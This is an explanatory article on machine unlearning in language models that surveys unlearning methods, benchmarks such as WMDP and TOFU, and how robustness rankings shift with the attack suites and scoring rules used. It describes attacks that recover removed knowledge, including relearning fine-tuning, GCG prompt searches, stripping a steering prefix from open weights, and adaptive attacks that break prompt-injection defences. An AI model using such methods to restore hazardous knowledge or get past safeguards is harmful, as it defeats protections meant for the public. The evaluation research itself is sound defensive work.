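# How robustness rankings of machine unlearning methods depend on the attacks used to test them

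## Unlearning methods, attacks and robustness rankings

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. It began with privacy law, because people with a legal right to have their records deleted may reasonably want them removed from any model that learned from them. With large language models, people also want to remove copyrighted novels and hazardous knowledge, such as how to handle dangerous pathogens. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers published since 2021.

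An unlearning method changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. It uses a forget set of text whose influence should be removed and a retain set of text on which behaviour should stay the same. In principle, the perfect solution is to train a new model on everything except the forget set, and this never-trained reference is the standard for real absence of the knowledge. Qiu and colleagues point out that almost nobody can produce one for a large language model, because retraining costs too much and outsiders cannot access the training data. Developers therefore adjust the finished model instead, and someone then has to find out whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it.

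Evaluators test an unlearned model by attacking it, that is, by trying to make it show the knowledge it was meant to lose. An attack may be an oddly worded question or a little further training. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains why such tests matter more for unlearning than for refusal training, the usual safeguard, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place for anyone who gets past the refusal, whereas an unlearned model should no longer have it. To compare methods, an evaluator runs the same set of attacks, called an attack suite, against each method and ranks them by robustness. The ranking can change with the suite, partly because the methods change the model in different ways.

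### One objective, three families

Nearly all methods that change the weights fit one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \ \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is small when the model has stopped showing the knowledge. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is small when the model still behaves well elsewhere. For $\ell_r$, most methods use the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. A large $\lambda$ protects the model's utility, meaning its performance on everything it was meant to keep, but weakens forgetting.

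Unlearning runs are usually short. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) ran each of twelve methods for 125 steps with four examples per step, or about 500 passages. It would be a little surprising if so brief an adjustment had removed what the model learned over months of pre-training. The study also sorts the methods into three families by forget loss.

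Methods in the output-divergence family push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. The crudest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of the forget-set text. GradDiff (gradient difference) adds the retain loss to this. The gradient-ascent loss has no lower bound. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed that an example the model has already forgotten keeps changing the weights as much as before, so the model drifts at a steady rate until it produces gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

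Their remedy, NPO, takes its loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique that trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a dispreferred answer. NPO keeps only the dispreferred half and puts the forget set there:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

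The fraction, $r$, is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ for input $x$, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The gradient from each example equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start of training, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. If training then halves the probability of every token in a 30-token answer, the whole answer becomes about a billion times less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the multiplier falls to about 0.22. Examples therefore affect training less as the model forgets them. Zhang and colleagues proved that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the two methods become the same.

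SimNPO removes the original model from NPO's formula and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that the comparison with the original model leads NPO to keep pushing barely memorised forget-set examples further from their starting point, while it gives too little weight to strongly memorised ones.

The representation-change family works inside the network, on the activations, which are the vectors of numbers that intermediate layers compute on the way to an output. Its best-known member is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning):

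$$\ell_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer when the model reads $x$, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ is a scale factor. Training moves the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless point, while a retain loss keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. RMU comes from the WMDP project. An early version of the WMDP paper used a forerunner called CUT, whose direction was the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" it. Li and colleagues found that updating three layers was enough. The rest of the network keeps its original weights, which matters when an attacker has access to the model's internals.

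Representation rerouting (RR) trains a model's new activations to be orthogonal to its old ones, without a fixed target point, by reducing their cosine similarity to zero and no further. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) built RR to interrupt harmful answers of any kind and measured how often models complied with harmful requests, so their results concern refusal. RR appears in unlearning comparisons only because evaluators later used it to train models on forget sets and tested them for lost knowledge.

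Methods in the trained-rejection family give the model something to say in place of the forgotten answer. The plainest is IDK, for "I don't know":

$$\ell_{\text{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\ y\in D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is the ordinary training loss with the true answers replaced by rejections from the set $D_{\text{IDK}}$. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used a hundred phrasings of "I do not know the answer". DPO can also train the model to give these rejections, with the rejection as the preferred answer and the true answer as the dispreferred one. Of the three families, this one is the most similar to refusal training, and the IDK loss does not penalise knowledge that remains in the weights but goes unsaid.

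ELM (erasure of language memory) is hard to classify. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) run the original model on a hazardous text twice, once with a prefix that announces an expert and once with a prefix that announces a novice. They raise the probability of words that the novice version favours, lower the probability of those that the expert version favours, and train the model to match the result. They want the model to write fluently without showing knowledge of the subject, rather than refuse. Fan, Wang and colleagues count ELM as rejection because they regard its outputs as refusal-like, but it could equally be classed as output divergence with a better-chosen target.

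Even before any attack, how well these unlearning methods work depends a good deal on the model and the tuning. In experiments by Gandikota and colleagues, RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 30.5%, where guessing gives 25%. On Llama-3-8B, RMU cut accuracy only from 71.2% to 49.4% and lowered the general knowledge score by 22 points. ELM cut accuracy on the same model to 33.3% and lowered the general knowledge score by 5 points. Gandikota and colleagues developed ELM and ran the RMU tests themselves, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

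### Variants hardened against attack

Four additions recur in robustness comparisons. Each makes the model rehearse, during unlearning, for some disturbance it may meet afterwards.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to withstand changes to its hidden activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a two-step loop for the refusal setting. The inner step searches for a small change to the activations that makes the unwanted answer more likely and the wanted one less likely. The outer step trains the weights to give the wanted answer despite that change. Unlearning comparisons usually apply LAT on top of RMU.

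Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst step away from them within a small set radius, whereas ordinary training only looks for weights at which the loss is low. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) applies SAM to the forget loss of NPO, on the reasoning that an attacker who fine-tunes the model briefly moves the weights only a short distance.

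Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was developed for models that must work under changed conditions, and it favours solutions that remain good across several training environments. In the unlearning version, the changed condition is later fine-tuning, and the method adds a penalty computed on a single fine-tuning dataset unrelated to the forget set. Fan, Wang and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports an average gain in robustness of 23% over plain RMU across six fine-tuning tasks. The benefit carried over to tasks that the penalty had not used.

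TAR (tampering attack resistance) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on the hazardous domain, as an attacker would, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights to make that fine-tuning ineffective. This is meta-learning, because the training optimises how the model responds to further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the simulated attacks run for up to 64 steps, and longer simulations gave more protection than shorter ones. In one biosecurity test, the attacker's loss stayed high for all 1,000 steps of a real attack, far more than the 64 simulated in training, though the test used a single learning rate.

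Comparisons that include these variants have an easily missed bias towards defences built for the attacks most common in the suite. A suite with many unrelated fine-tuning attacks will tend to favour IRM, and one with many short relearning runs will tend to favour SAM and TAR. This advantage is fair, since a defence should work against the attack it was built for, but it means that the choice of suite partly determines which method ranks first.

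### Three test beds

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote them, 4,157 in the early version of the paper, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions test knowledge adjacent to the dangerous material, such as precursors and components, so that the benchmark can be public. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release, and their models scored about the same on those as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. A successful method lowers accuracy to about 25%, the level expected by chance, while scores on general tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stay about the same. The forget set for biology consists of research papers and does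 not include the questions, so the method has to remove a field of knowledge using only samples of it.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests whether a model can forget some of 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 20 questions and answers about each author, fine-tuned models on the whole set, and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the models learn about the authors only during fine-tuning, it takes little compute to make a reference model that never saw the forgotten ones, by fine-tuning a second copy on the remaining authors only. For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator computes how probable the model finds wrong answers relative to a correct one. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model and the reference. The p-value is the score for forgetting, and a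 high value means the test found no significant difference between the two models. When the task was to forget only 2 authors, none of the four baseline methods scored above the customary threshold of 0.05.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores unlearning methods on six criteria, using BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. The unlearned model should not reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was trained on it. It should also keep its utility, and the method should handle large forget sets and repeated deletion requests. A model that assigns the forgotten text an abnormally low probability reveals that it was trained on that text, as does one that assigns it too high a probability, so unlearning more aggressively can worsen the privacy score. Of eight methods, only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

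TOFU and MUSE add knowledge to a model by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning, so the unlearned model can be compared with one that was never trained on that knowledge. WMDP tests knowledge that a model picked up from many scattered sources during pre-training. This is closer to the real problem, but the only available reference for a model without the knowledge is chance-level performance. Fan, Wang and colleagues use WMDP because, they say, the preparatory fine-tuning for TOFU and MUSE already damages a model's general abilities, which makes utility harder to measure. Because of these differences, a robustness result from one kind of benchmark is weak evidence about the other.

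### What an attacker can reach

Attacks require different levels of access to the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box attack uses the model's weights, gradients or activations to find an input or change the model. Gradients measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output.

A prompt attack changes only the input text. It is black-box if a person or another model writes the prompt, and white-box if a program finds it using gradients. The standard white-box program is GCG, which builds a string of odd-looking tokens by trial and improvement. Li and colleagues tried it on a 34-billion-parameter model. The attack succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, while the version unlearned with CUT still produced gibberish after 2,500. They tested two questions and call the experiment qualitative.

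A tampering attack changes the model's weights or internal activations. The most discussed is the relearning attack, which fine-tunes the unlearned model on data from the forgotten domain. Unrelated fine-tuning trains the model on data from outside that domain, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, a company that adapts an open model to its customer emails could unknowingly restore hazardous knowledge.

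Which of these is possible depends on how the developer releases the model.

| Release | What an outsider can reach | Attacks this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Text in and text out, sometimes token probabilities | Prompts from people or other models; gradient-found prompts borrowed from a similar open model |
| Hosted model with a fine-tuning interface | The same, plus training on the customer's own data | Also relearning and unrelated fine-tuning, within the provider's limits |
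| Open weights | Gradients, activations and weights | Everything, including direct edits to activations or weights |

In the middle row, a customer can change the weights without ever seeing them, so the attack counts as tampering even though the model stays on the provider's machines. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider run the unlearning procedure after the customer's fine-tuning and before serving the result. Resistance to relearning would then matter less than it does for open weights, where the developer cannot intervene after an attacker's fine-tuning.

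Other papers classify attacks differently. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) adds a gray-box attacker between black-box and white-box, who knows the model's architecture or knows that it has undergone unlearning. It also counts GCG as a black-box attack. An attacker can enter the finished GCG string through a text box, but finding that string requires gradients, so GCG is white-box if attacks are classified by the access needed to create them. Two papers can therefore both report robustness to "black-box attacks" after testing different kinds of attack.

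Some unlearning methods leave the model's weights unchanged. *CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small helper model to write a prefix for each question that steers the large model away from the forbidden subject. This works very well when the model is tested only through prompts. On Zephyr-7B, it reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 24.8%, compared with 43.1% for NPO in the same experiments. *CAP* lists full recoverability as an advantage, but once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the helper. Accuracy then returns to 63.7% without any attack, while the NPO model would remain at 43.1%. The same problem applies to any filter that a provider places around a model. Maini and colleagues excluded prompt-based unlearning from TOFU, arguing that it gives no real privacy. That seems too harsh for hosted models, where an attacker has to get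 past the prefix, but such methods do not belong in a robustness ranking for open-weight models.

### Rankings and how to compare them

A robustness ranking lists unlearning methods from most to least robust by one of three measures, or by some average of them. The post-attack score measures how much forgotten knowledge a model shows after an attack, so a lower score means the method is more robust. Recovery is the post-attack score minus the score before the attack. The worst-case score is the highest post-attack score over all the attacks considered.

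A rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when knowing one order doesn't help to guess the other. The following example uses four invented methods, P, Q, R and S, with accuracies in percent on a four-choice test.

| Method | Before attack | After prompt attack | Rank | After relearning | Rank |
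|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 26 | 30 | 1 | 58 | 3 |
| Q | 28 | 33 | 2 | 41 | 1 |
| R | 31 | 38 | 3 | 62 | 4 |
| S | 40 | 45 | 4 | 47 | 2 |

The commonest version, Spearman's, works from the difference $d$ between each method's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The absolute differences are 2 for P, 1 for Q, 1 for R and 2 for S, and their squares add up to 10. With $n = 4$ the denominator is 4 × 15 = 60, so $\rho = 1 - 60/60 = 0$. Kendall's coefficient compares pairs of methods. Three of the six pairs are in the same order under both attacks and three swap, so the result is (3 − 3)/6, which is also 0. Someone who ran only the prompt attack would therefore learn nothing about the order under relearning.

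In the same table, the top method under relearning depends on the measure used. Q ranks first by post-attack score, with 41, while S ranks first by recovery, with a gain of only 7 points. S gained so little because it had forgotten little in the first place. Fan, Wang and colleagues build their overall robustness ranking from recoveries, so a method can rank well without having removed much.

Mean ranks also depend on which attacks are included. Over the two attacks, Q has a mean rank of 1.5 and P has 2, so Q leads. If two more prompt attacks are added that give the same order as the first, P's mean rank becomes 1.5 and Q's 1.75, so P leads, although neither model has changed. Adding such attacks does not affect the worst-case score. In the example, this score matches the relearning column because relearning recovers more than prompting from every method. However, the discovery of one stronger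 attack can change the whole order. Published comparisons do disagree in these ways, between attacks and also between measures of success on the same models.

Rank correlations based on only a few methods call for some caution. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, and 4 of those orders correlate with any given order at 0.8 or higher, so a correlation that high occurs by chance one time in six. Eight methods have 40,320 possible orders, so a high correlation is much less likely to be chance. Ranks also ignore the size of the differences between methods. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 30% has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points, so two methods at 30% and 31% may well swap places in a second run. Rank correlation treats that swap the same as one between neighbouring methods 30 points apart.

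## What a finite set of attacks can prove

The worst-case score covers only the attacks somebody has run. A developer about to release a model would rather know the highest score any attacker could reach. That depends on the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For unlearning, the threat model also has to limit the attacker's data and training time. Without a limit, an attacker could teach an open model the whole subject from textbooks and get a high score even from a never-trained reference, so all methods would tie.

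### Why a suite gives only a lower bound

Let $T$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let $s(A,a)$ be the post-attack score of method $A$ under attack $a$. The true worst-case score of $A$ is

$$S^*(A)=\sup_{a\in T}\,s(A,a)$$

The supremum is the smallest number that no allowed attack exceeds. An attack suite $F$ is a finite part of $T$, and an evaluator who runs it learns

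$$\hat S(A)=\max_{a\in F}\,s(A,a)\ \le\ S^*(A)$$

The inequality holds because every attack in $F$ is also in $T$, while $T$ contains many attacks that nobody has tried. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about image classifiers, where any attack gives a lower bound on the true risk but computing the true risk is intractable. For language models, there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, according to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Random sampling doesn't help much either. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one in a billion inputs, so a million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

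Suppose the suite gives 35% for A and 50% for B. These are lower bounds on the true scores, so $S^*(A)$ could be anywhere from 35% to 100% and $S^*(B)$ anywhere from 50% to 100%. The results cannot rule out true scores of 70% for A and 52% for B, which would make B the more robust method.

An upper bound on A can. If someone proves that no allowed attack gets more than 45% from A, then

$$S^*(A)\ \le\ 45\%\ <\ 50\%\ =\ \hat S(B)\ \le\ S^*(B)$$

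and A is more robust. This needs no upper bound on B. To prove that A is the most robust of ten methods, one upper bound on A is enough, together with an attack on each of the other nine that scores above it. Proving the whole order takes upper bounds on nine of the ten.

High scores are therefore more conclusive than low ones. Once an attack has recovered 50% from B, no later attack can bring B's true score below that, but a better attack on A would raise its score above 35%.

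Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between the true worst case and the measured one. In the example, the measured order is correct if A's obscurity exceeds B's by less than 15 points. Anyone who treats a suite's ranking as the true ranking assumes that every method has about the same obscurity to that suite.

Experiments by Uesato and colleagues show how badly this assumption can fail. Image classifiers are scored by their accuracy under attack, so a higher score means a more robust classifier, and the score under any one attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest attack. In earlier tests, a defence called PixelDefend, which cleans up images before classifying them, kept 75% accuracy, while adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, kept 47%. Uesato and colleagues then used attacks that don't rely on gradients.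 PixelDefend fell below 10%, while adversarial training stayed close to 47%. Even this reversed order is unproved, since a better attack might lower the accuracy of adversarial training further.

The same doubt applies to unlearning methods that scramble activations. When the GCG search by Li and colleagues failed, the knowledge may have been gone, or the scrambled activations may have left the search without a useful gradient.

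### Where an upper bound could come from

Image classification has at least one comparison that meets the standard. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked nine classifiers of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. One classifier had a proof that its accuracy under such changes is at least 93.32%. The attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. The same attacks reduced the accuracy of each of the other eight to 92.83% or lower. Future attacks therefore cannot change the finding that the classifier with the proof is more robust than the other eight against changes of this size.

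Such proofs usually replace the attacker's problem with an easier one that a computer can solve exactly, and whose solution is at least as damaging as any real attack. They work best when the network is small and the attacker's changes are precisely limited. Language models are large and attacks on their unlearning have no such limits, so upper bounds would have to come from another method.

The obvious candidate is retraining without the forget set. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) defines exact unlearning as a procedure whose results have the same probability distribution as those of retraining. With $D$ for all the training data:

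$$P\big(\mathrm{Train}(D\setminus D_f)\big)=P\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(D,\,D_f,\,\mathrm{Train}(D))\big)$$

If an unlearned model has the same distribution as a reference model never trained on the deleted data, every attack has the same expected score on both. SISA takes less compute than full retraining because it trains several constituent models on separate subsets of the data and retrains only the one whose subset contained the deleted item. It is hard to apply to a large language model, which is normally a single network trained on all the data.

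Even exact unlearning guarantees only that the attack score matches that of a reference model never trained on the target data, and that score may be high. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) tested such a reference on TOFU and found that a considerable share of its answers contained the target knowledge, including some that would be hard to guess. This is probably because TOFU's fictitious authors resemble one another. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes the general point that removing particular data does not remove what a model can infer from patterns in the rest.

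Retraining also removes only the data identified for removal. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) studied an image classifier whose training data included poisoned images, which taught it to respond to a hidden trigger. When only 10% of the poisoned images were known, retraining without them left the trigger working 76–100% of the time. Editing one layer instead cut this to 1.5–7.8%, but the trigger came back after one to ten steps of further training. A suite of input attacks would therefore rank the edit well ahead of retraining, although the edited model still stores the trigger.

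The same paper achieves exact deletion for networks whose weights come from formulas instead of training. In all 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched retraining up to rounding error. For ordinary networks trained by gradient descent, the paper proves that no test of a model's outputs can show that the data are gone.

For language models, the closest thing to retraining is filtering hazardous material out before pre-training, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Its models appear to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than any earlier work had tested. This is encouraging, but the result again covers only the attacks tested, so it gives no upper bound on what other attacks could achieve.

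A formal guarantee might instead limit what fine-tuning can achieve. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) considers an attacker who fine-tunes the released weights, and counts the training steps until the loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen level. A certificate would be a quantity, computed from the release, that guarantees a minimum number of steps. The paper concludes that low information content cannot serve as a certificate without further assumptions about how the attack's training proceeds. This makes sense, because a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it quickly.

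Other defences slow fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that when a defence works by changing the rate at which training converges, an attacker who adapts to it can bypass it efficiently.

Guarantees about outputs are easier to obtain but cover less. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much a model's outputs reveal about the forgotten subject, and a lower bound on how much its hidden layers retain. Changing only the model's final stage can make the upper bound very small, but the lower bound depends on the earlier layers and stays above zero. The upper bound may be useful for a hosted model, but it gives no protection once the weights are public.

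Two substitutes for a proven bound can help predict attack success. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures the knowledge left in a model's internal representations and finds strong positive correlations between this measure and attack success. Che and colleagues propose using fine-tuning attacks to estimate conservatively what unknown prompts could extract. Both approaches rely on patterns in the models tested so far, which may not hold for a new method. For large language models, nobody can yet prove that every possible attack on one unlearning method would score lower than existing attacks have scored against another.

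### Dominance and the rules for combining attacks

An evaluator can still say which method did better on the suite, and the answer is clear when method A dominates method B, meaning that A has the lower score under every attack. A then leads by worst case, mean score and mean rank, and no rule that penalises higher scores can put B ahead. In the earlier example, P and Q both dominate R, and Q dominates S, but dominance does not settle the other three pairs. Adding an attack can end dominance but never create it, so a more varied suite tends to settle fewer pairs.

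The order of the remaining pairs depends on how the evaluator combines the scores. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main options for image classifiers. If the defender knows how often each attack will occur, the natural measure is an average weighted by those frequencies. A plain mean treats all attacks as equally likely. The evaluator can instead score each model on the attack that works best against it. Another option is to set a separate limit for each attack and check whether a model meets them all, which avoids a single ranking.

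Averaging results across attacks makes sense when the concern is accidental recovery, such as customers restoring hazardous knowledge through unrelated fine-tuning. Evaluators could in principle find out which kinds of fine-tuning are common and weight them accordingly. A deliberate attacker will pick whichever attack works, so the worst case is the better guide to that risk, provided it includes only attacks the attacker could carry out.

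Average and worst-case scores can differ greatly. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They expressed each result as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained specifically against that attack. The best average score was 67.76%, and the best worst-case score was 3.30%. The top three models by worst case ranked fourth to sixth by average. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a similar gap for ten image models. When the tests went from one kind of pixel change to several, measured robustness fell by 12.3 percentage points on average and by 23.5 in the worst case.

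A worst-case score can depend on a single type of attack. Dai and colleagues found that longer training raised average robustness but lowered worst-case robustness. The decline came entirely from elastic attacks, which warp the image. Under every other type, the worst-case result improved. The score's sensitivity to one attack type reflects a real weakness, because an attacker who knows that a model fails under warping will use warping.

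Mean rank is a popular compromise, and Fan and colleagues use it to rank methods overall. It gives an attack with a wide spread of scores no more weight than one with a narrow spread, but the order of two methods can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. In the following invented example, A beats B under attacks 1 and 2 but loses to B under attack 3. C and D rank between B and A under attack 3 and behind both under attacks 1 and 2.

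| Method | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean score | Worst case | Mean rank, A and B only | Mean rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 32 | 60 | 40.7 | 60 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 34 | 36 | 45 | 38.3 | 45 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 40 | 41 | 50 | 43.7 | 50 | – | 2.67 |
| D | 42 | 44 | 55 | 47.0 | 55 | – | 3.67 |

When only A and B are compared, A ranks 1, 1 and 2 and B ranks 2, 2 and 1, so A leads with a mean rank of 1.33 against 1.67. When C and D are added, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4 while B's stay the same, so B leads with 1.67 against 2.00. The order reverses even though neither A nor B has been retested, because A now loses to B by three places instead of one under the third attack and still wins by only one place under each of the other two. B leads by mean score and by worst case in both comparisons.

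Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) tested whether two of seven real classifiers differed significantly across 54 datasets. They repeated the test with each possible pair of the other five classifiers added to the pool, and the difference was significant in seven of the ten pools. They also describe how a researcher can unintentionally bias the result by entering a new method along with several weaker variants of it. When the new method beats its rival, the variants push the rival several places down, but when the rival wins, it finishes only one place ahead.

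Comparisons of unlearning methods often include a basic method and several hardened versions of it, so the verdict on any two methods could realistically depend on which others are included. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared, such as counting how often each one wins. The verdict then doesn't depend on the other methods, though it still depends on the choice of attacks.

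Mean scores avoid the problem of irrelevant methods, but near-duplicate attacks skew them just as they skew mean ranks. In the table, B leads with a mean of 38.3 to A's 40.7. Suppose the evaluator adds two rewordings of attack 1 that give the same scores as the original. A's mean becomes 182/5 = 36.4 and B's becomes 183/5 = 36.6, so A now leads, although the rewordings add no new information. One remedy is to average within each group of similar attacks first, and then across groups. Evaluators must still decide which attacks count as similar, and they may well disagree.

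### AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the defence

Researchers studying adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them, ran into these difficulties years before anyone ranked unlearning methods. By 2020 they had published dozens of defences, and most papers tested theirs only with PGD, an attack that adjusts the pixels step by step along the gradient, or with weaker versions of it. Croce and Hein showed that a badly chosen step size or loss function can make PGD fail, so that a weak defence looks strong.

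AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that set their own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 models that had no random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, whose accuracy differed from the published figure by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those.

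The ranking changed as well. In the largest group, 25 classifiers of small colour photographs, the two highest published figures were 68.7% and 66.9%. AutoAttack reduced them to 36.45% and 26.93%, which put those classifiers 17th and 22nd. The variety of attacks mattered a good deal. On one model, the first version of PGD left 89.48% accuracy, while the second reduced it to zero.

Counting an image as a success if any attack works on it gives a tighter bound than taking the single best attack overall, because different attacks may succeed on different images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already recommended this rule. However, it doesn't carry over directly to four-choice tests such as WMDP. A model that guesses at random under each of four attacks will get a given question right at least once with probability $1-0.75^4$, or about 68%. With eleven attacks,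 the probability is about 96%. Counting any correct answer as recovered knowledge would therefore credit a model with a lot of knowledge it doesn't have. For multiple-choice tests it is safer to use the highest overall accuracy under any single attack, and to keep the per-question rule for free-text answers, which are hard to guess.

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and k-winners-take-all, a defence that failed in the same year, shows why they were right not to claim more. This defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the output jump, so the gradient is nearly useless to an attacker. AutoAttack left one version of the defence with 18.5% accuracy. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) guessed that averaging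 would smooth out the jumps, so they averaged each gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image. Their attack reduced another version, for which the original paper had claimed 50% accuracy, to 0.16%.

They used an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Standard attacks use settings that worked against earlier defences and may not suit a new one. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks. Nearly all of the papers proposing those defences had included adaptive attacks, but had often reused one designed for a different defence. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If they are right, no fixed suite of attacks can replace adaptive ones.

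More recent work on refusals and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a language model reads) suggests the same, though it does not cover unlearning. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rates originally reported for the majority of these defences were near zero. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also warns that tests with non-adaptive attacks can overstate protection.

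Adaptive attacks raise the lower bound, but they make it harder to compare methods. Nasr and colleagues chose a different attack for each defence and kept each original paper's test procedure, and they say their results are not necessarily comparable across defences. If a team spends a month attacking method A and an afternoon attacking method B, the attacks on A may succeed more often only because of the extra effort. A fixed suite of attacks treats all methods alike but may miss more weaknesses in some than in others. A reasonable compromise is to adapt an attack to each method with similar effort, then run all of these attacks on every method.

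Independent testing matters for the same reason. According to *TamperBench* (2026), papers on defences against tampering often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers have found that the best defences hold for only several hundred steps.

Some unlearning papers now include adaptive attacks. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a method that alters minor components of a model's activations, and tests it with an attack that fine-tunes the unlearned model until its activations match the original model's. The attack recovered almost all the knowledge that gradient ascent had removed. It recovered much less when a stronger existing method was used, and several times less again when the new component was added. The comparison is fair in that all three faced the same attack, though the new method's developers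 also designed that attack. The attacker also has the original model, which already contains all the knowledge, so the test is more informative about what the unlearned model retains than about any threat it would face in use.

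## Comparisons that use prompts alone

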